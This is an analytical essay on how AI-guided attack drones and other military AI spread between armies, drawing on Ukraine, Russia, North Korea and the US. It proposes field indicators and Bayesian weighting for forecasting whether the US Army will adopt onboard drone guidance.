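Steckler reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law charges $300 for its module. That adds 30 per cent to the cost of a $1,000 drone, so the module pays for itself if it raises the share of launches that hit from 15 per cent to just under 20. On a $400 drone, the share would have to reach about 26 per cent. In 2025, Ukrainian manufacturers and officers estimated it at 70 to 80 per cent. Even if those estimates were far too high, price would not stop an army from using a working module.

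Horowitz predicted in 2018 that Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone footage threatens no high-status job. By contrast, the US Navy passed over an armed successor to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and chose a drone that refuels crewed fighters. The forecast about Maven held up well. According to Steckler, an official at the agency that ran much of Maven told reporters that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000.

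Software that ran a battle would be much harder to adopt. Officers would have to give up decisions, and the army would need to train and promote people who understood both the software and the fighting. Horowitz also expected such software to be hard to copy, because few companies sell anything that does a similar job.

### Three other explanations

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who took part in the 2022 study that rejected a drone revolution, think Horowitz's approach leaves out how hard modern weapons are to build. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2018) compares two attempts to catch up with a leading power. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite reverse engineering and cyber espionage. The Gillis conclude that weapons have become so complex that copying no longer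 saves much time or money. In *War on the Rocks*, they illustrate this complexity with software. At 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, a fighter with a million lines would have 5,900 defects, and modern fighters have several million.

In *Engines of power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that matters because people use it throughout an economy. They expect such a technology to affect many military tasks, spread slowly, and help armed forces partly by raising civilian productivity. They therefore expect it to favour armed forces with a strong industrial base in that technology. Ding has argued elsewhere that the ability to spread an invention matters more than having made it.

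Other scholars emphasise culture or rivalry. Horowitz draws on Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire to suggest measuring how open a military is to new ideas. He warns that the argument can become circular, because it is hard to tell whether an army was open to a technology until it has adopted it. Theo Farrell found that the Irish Army, after independence, copied the form of more powerful armies even when this did not suit it. A small state today might similarly buy a few advanced fighters because serious air forces have them, when thousands of cheap drones would protect it better. Neorealists explain states' behaviour by the dangers they face, so they expect threatened states to adopt whatever helps them survive, as E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* summarises.

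These accounts mostly agree about the guidance module. It is too simple for the Gillis' argument to matter much, and threatened states badly want it. They disagree about complex systems, such as software that coordinates thousands of drones with artillery and aircraft. Horowitz would ask which army can reorganise around them, the Gillis who can make them work reliably, and Ding and Dafoe which country has the AI industry to support them. A country could lead on one of these and trail on another. Ukraine has reorganised quickly but depends on foreign chips, while the United States leads in AI but has been slow to reorganise.

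They also disagree about speed. In 2018 Horowitz thought civilian demand might spread military AI quickly, which would make any lead short, though he allowed for the opposite. Ding and Dafoe expect a long delay. Both could be right if parts such as guidance modules spread within a few years and the larger effects take decades.

### Unable or unwilling?

The Gillis also challenged one of Horowitz's statistical tests. Among 233 terrorist groups, Horowitz found that younger ones were more likely to take up suicide bombing, which he treated as a disruptive innovation that rigid organisations resist. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, the Gillis objected that he had counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 even if the group had lasted only a year. They also noted that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, perhaps intending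 to use it. Horowitz tried another way of measuring age, but the Gillis replied that his test still could not separate groups that were unable to adopt the method from groups that did not want to.

The objection matters for armies too. An army that expects its radio links to work has little reason to buy software that flies a drone without one. Its decision not to buy is therefore no evidence of whether it could use the software, and it could change its mind within weeks of facing an effective jammer. The Gillis accept that organisation limits the spread of drone warfare, so they don't reject Horowitz's main idea.

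### Why a smaller power at war may go first

Adoption-capacity theory seems to favour rich states, but three conditions can put a smaller power ahead.

Armies in danger have more reason to risk using faulty equipment. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new uncrewed system, and it now takes as little as two weeks, Steckler reports. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that nobody worried about faulty equipment: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is sensible when the equipment is cheap and the alternative is losing the war. An army at peace gains little from having a weapon a year early, and its officers would have to explain any accidents.

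A smaller power also often has less to protect. Ukraine had no large navy or modern air force whose commanders stood to lose money to drones. The advantage is only relative, though. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. The army's need at the front overcame their doubts after Russia had gained an early lead.

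Commercial parts and low wages let a poorer state enter the competition. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker about $500 a month, while a comparable American worker earns more than $5,000. Ukraine can also use Chinese components, which the United States restricts in its weapons. One manufacturer told CNN that this restriction made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive".

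Danger alone is not enough to make a state adopt new military technology, as Armenia's weak air defences in 2022 show. Ukraine had more money from allies than Armenia did, a large pool of engineers, and volunteers who had been writing military software since 2014.

Adopting a technology first does not always bring a lasting advantage. The enemy can buy the same parts and take apart captured drones. Ukraine and Russia have both used Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia obtains through grey markets. In the mid-nineteenth century, Prussia gained an edge by combining railways, rifles and the telegraph. Every European country had these technologies, and Horowitz notes that Prussia's rivals then reorganised to combine them too. A pioneer can also keep an early method too long, as Italian airmen did with the fighter tactics they had learned in Spain.

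### The adoption curve

Innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, partly because units copy one another. At the start, few units have the new equipment, so few others see it work. The spread is fastest around the middle, when many units have the equipment and many others can still learn from them. Near the end, it slows because hardly any units are left to adopt it.

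The simplest version of the curve assumes that the odds of having the innovation grow by the same factor every year. The odds are the share of units that have it divided by the share that do not. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly 2 million, or about 0.5 per cent, which gives odds of 1 to 199. A share of one half means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds have to grow 199-fold:

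years to reach half = log(199) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

This takes about 4.8 years if the odds triple every year and about 2.3 years if they grow tenfold every year. These growth rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| Share of drones with AI guidance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double each year | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Odds triple each year | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% |
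| Odds grow tenfold each year | 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

In 2025 the three paths lie between 1 and 5 per cent, too close together for an outside observer counting drones to tell them apart. Two years later they range from 4 to 83 per cent. A tiny share is therefore poor evidence that a technology will stay marginal, but many technologies that reach 0.5 per cent never get any further, so it is also poor evidence that one will take off.

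The starting share matters less than the growth rate. If the true number of AI-enhanced drones in 2024 was four times as high, the odds would start at 1 to 49, and tripling them each year would bring the share to half in 3.5 years instead of 4.8. With the original starting share, raising the odds tenfold each year instead of threefold would shorten the time by 2.5 years.

AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, but how much the odds of a strike being AI-guided grew depends on the starting share. If total strikes stayed the same, a rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent of strikes would multiply the odds by about 10, while a rise from 5 to 50 per cent would multiply them by 19. If guidance works, the AI-guided share of strikes also overstates the share of drones that carry guidance. For example, if a fifth of the drones had guidance and hit 60 per cent of the time, while the rest hit 15 per cent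 of the time, the guided drones would score half the hits.

Adoption may also level off early, because fibre-optic control and skilled pilots compete with AI guidance. If AI guidance never suited more than 40 per cent of drones, it would never reach half of them, however fast it spread at first. An effective countermeasure could even reduce adoption.

### The United States: eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to adopting AI in the American military into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the test case, and asks which obstacles a major war would remove.

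| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection software for small onboard computers does about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Money helps, but some problems remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though units were leaving the Shadows at home | Gives way after early losses |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Shrinks quickly |
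| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to go |
| Industry | Drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earths | Output grows, but shortages last for years |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster, but commanders still want a minimum of safety |
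| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting Yemen's Houthis put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | Largely remains |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Shorter, but remains |

Several of these barriers are organisational, as Horowitz would expect. The role of industry fits Ding and Dafoe's account better, and the technical problems partly support Gilli and Gilli. Steckler used Horowitz's and Ding's work to frame the study, so the study is not an independent test of their theories. But Steckler has first-hand knowledge of one of the failures, having served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the Apache–Shadow pairing.

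The clearest exception is LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. The theory easily explains this, since the drone is cheap and simple and does a job that missile units already understand. The U.S. military took much longer to fit Shadow drones into helicopter units, where pilots had to share control and attention with another aircraft.

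Steckler expects war to remove political and bureaucratic barriers faster than barriers in manufacturing or training. The United States could then order new drones quickly but would be short of the components to build them and the people to use them well.

### Russia and its partners

Russia's case allows a closer comparison because the same army received several kinds of foreign help. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* finds that Russia did well with help that fitted its existing methods and badly with help that required a new way of working.

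Iran first sent Shahed drones to Russia in August 2022. Six months later the two countries began planning a factory in Russia. The factory now makes nearly 90 per cent of the Russian version locally. China's share of Russia's imports of the most sensitive components, including chips and machine tools, rose from 54 per cent in 2022 to 85 per cent in 2025. Russian factories could use many of these parts without redesigning their weapons.

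Russia has also bought satellite images from Chinese companies since at least 2023, but CSIS finds no sign that it can turn them into targets quickly. Its officers often have to send strike requests up to battalion level, and its counterpart to Ukraine's Delta system remains underdeveloped. By early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that this work was one and a half to two years behind schedule. In June 2026 Ukrainian drone crews attacked a Shahed launch site at Donetsk airport using coordinates they received about 15 minutes after a commercial satellite photographed the site.

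This is good evidence that reorganisation is harder than buying parts, but CSIS may overstate the gap, because outsiders can count Shaheds more easily than they can detect software for reading satellite images. Russia has also found ways around its slow chain of command. New targeting software reportedly cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes in some units, and the elite drone force Rubicon helped drive Ukraine out of Kursk. The dates don't support CSIS's claim that Chinese optical fibre made Rubicon possible, because Russia created the force eight months before Ukraine damaged Russia's only fibre plant in April 2025.

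CSIS also suggests that Russia has changed less because defeat would end Ukraine's existence as an independent state but not Russia's. Western donors trained Ukrainian troops and tested whether their systems worked with NATO's, while Russia's partners sent equipment and asked for payment or technology in return. These explanations are hard to separate because Ukraine had both the greater danger and the more demanding partners.

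### Veterans who become instructors

North Korea is a stricter test of whether an army can learn from someone else's war, because its troops arrived with little experience of drones. Captain Oleh Shyriaiev, who commanded Ukrainians fighting near Kursk, told NPR in *North Koreans fighting for Russia against Ukraine have grown skilled* (2025) that the North Koreans had learned quickly, going from Second World War tactics to "managing on the battlefield with drones". He had no reason to flatter them, although praising an enemy can be a way to excuse one's own losses.

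Ukrainian military intelligence says about 3,000 of these soldiers have gone home and that most become instructors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's use of North Korean troops* (2026). South Korean intelligence counted about 1,100 who returned in December 2025 and might go back to Russia, according to Gwara Media's *6,000 North Korean troops were killed or wounded in Russia's war*. Both figures can be true if the 1,100 were one of several rotations, but soldiers who return to Russia are not training anyone in North Korea.

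North Korea continued to gain experience in the summer of 2026. *North Korea boosts support for Russia to include drone operators, Ukraine says* (Paton Walsh, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence official's claim that a new wave of 8,500 troops included a drone unit. *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a Ukrainian estimate that up to 12,000 North Korean workers may also have gone to Russia's main Shahed factory at Alabuga. Most of this information comes from the Ukrainian and South Korean governments, which both benefit from showing that the partnership is dangerous.

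If the reports are right, North Korea is acquiring people who know how to organise the work, which adoption-capacity theory treats as a scarce resource. Germany rotated its airmen through Spain for much the same reason. Russia has struggled to use the North Koreans, who fight mostly in their own brigades. In December 2024 some of them killed eight Chechen soldiers who were fighting for Russia. An army can therefore learn a lot from a war while contributing relatively little to it.

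North Korea may not be able to use everything it learns. Ponomarenko (2026), in *North Korea's Irregular Warfare After Ukraine*, points out that the Korean border differs from Kursk and that South Korea has dedicated forces and sensors to catch infiltrators. He still finds signs that North Korea is adapting drones and camouflage for the border. None of these reports shows that the returning soldiers used AI guidance, so the reports are better evidence about the spread of drone warfare than about military AI.

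China is learning with far fewer losses. Ukrainian intelligence reported that 550 Chinese soldiers had trained in Russia and 180 Russians in China. CSIS judges that the exchange mainly passes Russia's battlefield lessons to China. China also makes most of the world's small drones, so on Ding and Dafoe's account it should gain more from these lessons than North Korea does. Under Horowitz's theory, its gains also depend on whether its army will let junior officers act on what their drones detect. Reorganisation slowed China's adoption of aircraft carriers, which its navy was only starting to run well in 2018 after two decades of work.

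### Which signals should count for most

Diffusion theory predicts how widely a capability will spread mainly from its price, the source of its parts and the training it needs. These facts are often available before anyone has reliable figures on how well the capability works. By the spring of 2025, outsiders knew that Ukraine's guidance modules were cheap, used commercial chips and took a day or less to learn. These facts were a stronger reason to expect the modules to spread than the disputed hit rates were.

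Adoption by a second army should count for more than repeated success by the first, because it shows the technology can work outside the conditions that produced it. The signal is strongest when the second army differs from the first. For example, the United States copied a drone designed in a much poorer country, and Russia put target-recognition software on its own drones. Months of use at the front are stronger evidence than a purchase, since an army can buy a weapon and leave it in storage, as American units did with their Shadow drones.

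A forecast of who will gain an advantage depends more on signs of reorganisation, such as a new branch of the armed forces, promotions for drone officers, permission for junior commanders to order strikes, and shorter testing times. These changes make dull news and seldom appear in combat videos, but official documents and interviews often reveal them. Ukraine's creation of a separate Unmanned Systems Force in 2024 was a more useful signal than any single strike, though it was only a start, because the new force also needs people, money and authority.

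First use deserves less weight than it usually gets. It shows that something is possible, which can matter a great deal to an engineer, but it shows little about the price, the error rate or who will be able to copy it. It is more informative when adopting the technology requires little reorganisation. A forecaster who watched Ukraine in 2025 had good reason to expect cheap guided drones in American hands within a year or two, but much less reason to expect American brigades to fight like Ukraine's drone regiments by then.

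## Indicators for forecasting military AI

Price, components and training time help forecasters predict which innovations will spread, but they also need figures that change from month to month during a war. Most figures that AI forecasters follow come from laboratories, ministries and companies, and each leaves out something that matters at the front.

### What forecasters watch now

A public benchmark measures how well a model does on a fixed test, usually on powerful computers. Ukraine's Avengers team built a more relevant test. According to CSIS, it uses pictures of Russian tanks in different colours, camouflaged, hidden in bushes and behind anti-drone nets, which the team keeps out of the training data. But this tests only recognition, not the effects of wind, failing batteries or pilots flying to the wrong field.

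A country's computing power is a good indicator of whether it can train the largest models, but not of whether it can field self-guiding drones. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia's self-guiding drones run on small commercial boards, one of which costs about $100. A country with hardly any data centres could therefore launch thousands of such drones.

Budgets show what a government intends to buy. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, ran a project called Foretell that broke large scenarios about AI into measures its 1,000 members could forecast, such as the size of the Pentagon's AI grants (Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020)). The method was sensible, but a grant may not lead to a working weapon. The Replicator programme was funded but delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands.

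Patents are an even slower indicator. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, and governments can keep military ones secret. Ukrainian firms mostly protect their lead by encrypting the software on their drones instead of patenting it, so it doesn't appear in patent searches.

Announcements are the least reliable indicator. In early 2024 Breaking Defense found that neither side's AI drones had made a measurable difference after more than four months of testing at the front. India's tenders for FPV drones failed, and a Croatian company is now helping to set up production there, according to Militarnyi's *Croatia’s Orqa to Help India Manufacture FPV Drones After Domestic Tenders Fail* (2026). The Pentagon declared in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force, but seven months later Steckler found mostly narrow tools.

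### How accurate past forecasts were

Long-range forecasts of military technology have been more accurate than one might expect. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about the weapons of 2020, mostly made in the 1990s. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each prediction had come true, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76.

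Statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI, which belongs mostly in the first group, although Kott and Perconti could not explain the difference.

The test was fairly easy. A statement counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or tried it in the field. One statement predicted loitering munitions that would home on targets autonomously, and a company advertising such a weapon would be enough to make it true, even if the weapon had never worked in a war. Nearly all the statements predicted that something would exist, so a person who said yes to every one would have scored about as well. The study also did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which Kott and Perconti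 consider a serious gap.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result of 76 per cent with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14 per cent of forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. The earlier study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have had to come true between 2014 and 2026. This requirement probably explains much of the gap, because it is easier to predict that a weapon will exist than to predict when.

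Kott and Perconti excluded use in war because it depends on whether a war breaks out. That makes sense for research managers, but military planners need to know who will use a weapon, how often and by what date.

### Questions that forecasters answer today

Forecasting panels now collect probabilities, which are easier to score than statements, but few of their questions concern AI in war. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys computer scientists, economists and others every month about AI's general abilities, adoption and effects. In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included questions on AI legislation and Russian cyberattacks on NATO countries. *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies* asked 30 experts how twelve technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040, so its forecasts will provide little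 feedback soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) used professional forecasters from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, to estimate how AI might enter nuclear command systems.

Metaculus (2025) also asks more directly when a G20 country will first field lethal AI weapons that need no human decision. The median forecast was May 2031, with a 25% chance of it happening before late April 2029, but only 17 people had answered. Russia belongs to the G20, so if its drones over Kyiv in December 2026 chose their own targets, the event may already have happened, depending on what "field" means.

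Another question is whether "slaughterbots", small drones that kill without a human decision, will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. The page for Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) showed a forecast of 80 per cent in October 2025. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives a later forecast of 75 per cent.

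These events are dramatic, but outsiders may find them hard to confirm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that the organisers of forecasting tournaments for American intelligence chose questions that were easy to write and settle at the expense of usefulness to policy. Rates measured in a war could avoid both problems, since they are directly relevant to policy and new figures can arrive every few months.

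### Eight field indicators

An indicator is evidence for or against a specific claim, in this case that by the end of 2029 most of the small attack drones the US Army buys will have onboard guidance. For each change, the ratio in the last column of the table is how many times more likely the change would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Nobody has measured these ratios, so they are initial judgments to revise as forecasts come due.

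| Indicator | Definition | Source | Likely bias | Change that should move the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided share | Attack launches in which software steered the final approach, divided by all attack launches with that type of drone | Unit logs, ministry figures | Officials call almost any software AI | The odds triple within a year: 2 |
| Hit rate | Hits per 100 launches with and without guidance, on similar targets under the same jamming | Government trials | Makers choose easy targets | Guidance at least doubles the rate: 3. No gain: 1/3 |
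| Cost per hit | Cost of every drone launched, divided by hits | Contracts, hit rates | Sellers leave out misses and crews | Under half the cost of the next-best weapon: 1.5 |
| People per drone | Everyone a unit needs to fly, arm and repair its drones, divided by the drones it can keep in the air | Staffing tables, interviews | Demonstrations count only the operator | Halves in ordinary units: 2 |
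| Update time | Weeks from the first report of a countermeasure to a fix on half the drones in use | Software records, soldiers | Makers count release, not installation | Shorter than the enemy takes to produce the next countermeasure: 1.5 |
| Spread | Share of ordinary brigades using guidance every month | Purchase records, interviews | Makers count any unit that tried it | Passes half: 2 |
| Persistence | Hit rate six months after a countermeasure appears, divided by the rate before | Repeated trials | Failures get less publicity | Stays above two-thirds: 2. Falls below one-third: 1/3 |
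| Outside purchases | Armies not at war that have ordered guided drones a second time | Contracts, deliveries | Announcements, orders for training | Three armies besides the American one: 2 |

Of these indicators, the guided share is the most vulnerable to loose definitions. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" (quoted in DroneXL, *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, 2025). If any use of AI counts, the share is already close to 100 per cent and has almost no room to rise. A narrower measure is whether software steered the last few hundred metres, which can be checked in a unit's own logs.

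The denominator of an indicator also matters. Syrskyi said that drones made about 60 per cent of strikes on frontline targets in November 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones*, 2025), while Fedorov put their share of targets destroyed that year at over 80 per cent. Syrskyi also counted 304,000 drone missions and 81,500 targets hit. That is about 27 targets per 100 missions, but it is not a hit rate, because many of the missions were presumably reconnaissance.

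Hit rates need a fixed baseline, because the estimated gain from AI depends on the rate assumed for manual drones. In *Ukraine deploys AI powered drones against Russia*, Nover reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official put the manual rate at 30 to 50 per cent and predicted about 80 per cent with AI. Bondar's interviewees put the manual rate at 10 to 20 per cent. A rate of 80 per cent would be 1.6 to 2.7 times the official's baseline, but four to eight times the interviewees' baseline.

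Small trials can make AI guidance look more reliable than it is. RBC-Ukraine relays a report in *Le Monde* that all of the first ten launches with one Ukrainian guidance module hit their targets. Software with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would hit ten out of ten in about one trial in 18, so if 18 units tested it, at least one would probably have a perfect result to tell reporters about. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) recounts that a unit commander called Michael told *Forbes* his own tests had been inconclusive, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. If the hit rate rose from 15 to 30 per cent, the difference could easily be chance with 20 launches with the software and 20 without, but would be hard to put down to luck with 100 of each.

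Cost per hit has to include the drones that miss. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs $35,000 and hits its target less than 10 per cent of the time, so each hit costs more than $350,000. Founders Pledge puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a drone at around $1,000. At $400 to $1,000 a drone and a 15 per cent hit rate, one hit costs about $2,700 to $6,700, so the $1,000 figure probably omits most of the drones that missed. Cost per hit alone doesn't determine what an army buys. The US Marines chose two attack drones much more expensive than ordinary FPVs, and Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the choice to where the Marines expect to fight and how they would keep the drones supplied.

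The number of people per drone is harder to fake over a long period than in a demonstration. When one operator launched 20 Kargu drones in Turkey, the count left out the people who had armed and carried them. Training is an early indicator, because an army can't cut its crews until ordinary soldiers can do the work. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that AI guidance already helps inexperienced operators.

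The best available example of a measured update time is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones. Its team needs about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound to train the software, and then updates every station remotely. Attack drones are harder to update because someone may have to reach each one. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse targeting software, as a photograph published by Euromaidan Press shows. Paint is cheap and may not work, but its use is useful evidence that the crews take the software seriously, because they have no reason to promote a Ukrainian product.

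Company totals exaggerate how widely military AI has spread. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two merging firms' products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers, and that more than 70 military units use their autonomy systems. But the first figure includes ordinary cameras as well as guidance modules, and in the second, a unit that bought five modules counts the same as one that uses them daily. It also matters which units they are. Ukraine gave elite formations such as the Magyar's Birds regiment the job of creating a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, according to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2025), and these formations would naturally get new equipment first. Purchase records could show how widely the systems have spread. Ukrainian units have spent nearly $1 billion through Brave1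 Market, an online shop where they order their own equipment, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike drones*.

Analysts need to measure persistence more than once, because a failed capability can recover. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, came home disillusioned after six months of flying FPVs in Ukraine, partly because jamming stopped so many of them, and wrote *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). A year later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argued that Jajcay had been right at the time but that onboard guidance had since largely solved the problem. A capability that once worked can also stop working. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska says that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms can no longer disrupt supply lines.

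Recent purchases by armies outside the war are better evidence about drones than about AI. Finland ordered €14 million worth of FPV drones to train conscripts (Militarnyi, *Finland Orders €14 Million Worth of FPV Drones for Conscription Training*, 2026), and the US military bought another 1,320 F10 drones from a Ukrainian company (Safronov, *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones*, 2026). The American order is the stronger signal because repeat buyers have usually tried the product. Neither order is a reason to change a forecast about onboard guidance until someone establishes that the drones have it.

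### How to weigh a war unlike your own

Suppose a forecaster gives the claim about the US Army a 30 per cent chance of being true. A careful Ukrainian trial then finds that guidance doubles the hit rate under heavy jamming, a result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The forecast should rise, but it is hard to say how far because the American army may fight quite differently.

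It helps to work in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. At 30 per cent the odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × ratio^weight

The weight runs from 0, for a result that has no bearing on the other army, to 1, for a result that would hold equally well for that army.

- Full weight multiplies the odds by 3, giving 1.29, or 56 per cent.
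- Half weight multiplies them by the square root of 3, about 1.73, giving 0.74, or 43 per cent.
- Zero weight leaves them alone, at 30 per cent.

The exponent is a convenient rule of thumb. A stricter method would assume an even chance that the trial result carries over and treat the result as uninformative otherwise. That gives between 39 and 46 per cent, depending on how common such results would be anyway, so half weight is a fair approximation.

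The ratio should reflect how good the evidence is, including whether the event happened at all, and the weight should reflect how well the evidence transfers to the war being forecast. A forecaster who lowers both for the same doubt discounts the evidence twice. The UN report on Libya deserved a low ratio because nobody could check the attack. The destruction of Armenia's air defences deserved a high ratio because photographs documented it, but a reduced weight for anyone forecasting a war against better defences.

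To choose the weight, the forecaster should list the conditions that produced the result and ask which of them would differ elsewhere. A gun that pierces 33 millimetres of steel in Spain will do so anywhere, so the weight is close to 1. An example from Borchert and colleagues has a weight near zero. Russia could send threatening text messages to the families of Ukrainian soldiers partly because a Russian company owned one of Ukraine's mobile networks, and few attackers have that advantage. Guidance under jamming deserves a weight between these two, because radio works the same way everywhere but an American brigade might have aircraft that destroy the jammers. A weight of one half is reasonable when one important condition differs, and one quarter when several do. A weight of zero should be very rare, since it means that no result from that war could matter, however striking.

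The forecaster should write down the weight before calculating the new forecast, to avoid picking whichever number gives a comfortable answer. Ideally, one person sets the ratio and another sets the weight. A useful entry records the date, the claim, the starting forecast, the ratio, the weight, the condition that differs and an observation that would change the weight. For the American case, it might read, "The weight is one half because air power could remove the jammers. It would rise to 1 if an exercise with full air support found the same gain."

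The eight indicators move together, so multiplying all their ratios would count some of the same evidence more than once. A drone that hits more often will also cost less per hit, spread faster and attract foreign buyers. Multiplying all eight favourable ratios would raise a 30 per cent forecast to 99 per cent. A safer method multiplies only the largest ratio from each of three groups: performance (hit rate, cost per hit, persistence), adoption (guided share, spread, outside purchases) and organisation (people per drone, update time). The combined ratio is then 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which raises a 30 per cent forecast to 84 per cent at full weight and to 60 per cent at half weight.

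### Trying the indicators on three past wars

The list does only moderately well on the Spanish Civil War, the 1973 Arab-Israeli War and the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, even though anyone choosing indicators today knows how those wars turned out. The table adapts the indicators to the technology of each war and uses only what observers could have learned during the war or soon after it.

| War | Would have helped | Would have raised a false alarm | Nobody could measure |
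|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Share of bomber missions with fighter escorts; persistence of bombing against warned defenders; what Germany was buying | Persistence, applied to tanks | Results of well-supported tank attacks |
| 1973 | Update time, for Israeli tactics | Tank losses in the first days; people per missile | Hits per missile fired |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Persistence of the TB2; guided share | Share of losses credited to the TB2 | Hit rate and cost per hit |

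In Spain, persistence would have corrected one of Britain's largest errors. A forecaster who tracked how much less the bombing of Madrid achieved once Republican fighters had enough warning would have lowered the estimate of what bombers could do to London. A record of purchases would also have drawn attention to Germany's special aircraft for supporting troops. (Germany wasn't officially at war, but it would not qualify as an outside purchaser under a strict definition.)

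Observers who relied on persistence would have misjudged tanks, which failed at Seseña and again a year later at Fuentes de Ebro, both times without proper infantry support. A persistence figure therefore needs a note on how the army used the weapon. Observers who had recorded the lack of infantry support would have had good reason to give these failures little weight when judging an army that trained its tanks and infantry together.

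In 1973, Israeli tank losses in the first 36 hours would have suggested that the tank was obsolete, and the Sagger's two-man crew would have suggested a revolution in manpower. Update time would have suggested otherwise, because Israeli crews changed their tactics during the war. The decisive figure, the share of tanks that missiles had destroyed, was in a secret CIA study, so only a forecaster with a security clearance could have used it.

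In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israel's loss rate over Egypt fell sharply after the first four days because pilots had stopped attacking the canal bridges. An observer who saw only the loss rate could have concluded that a countermeasure was defeating Egypt's missiles. Observers need to record which missions the other side has stopped flying as well as its losses on those it still flies.

When the Nagorno-Karabakh war ended, Turkish drone losses in Syria and Libya were already on record and would have cautioned a forecaster against expecting the TB2 to fly freely over a stronger army. The share of autonomously guided strikes was close to zero apart from some loitering munitions, which correctly implied that the war should hardly change forecasts about AI. But the TB2 caused a large share of the recorded losses, which encouraged exaggeration of its effectiveness, and outsiders had no count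 of misses from which to calculate a hit rate and correct it.

No single indicator worked in all three wars. The indicator with the largest ratio in the list, hit rate under controlled conditions, was unavailable in all of them. Armies would have to run trials to measure it.

### Keeping score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

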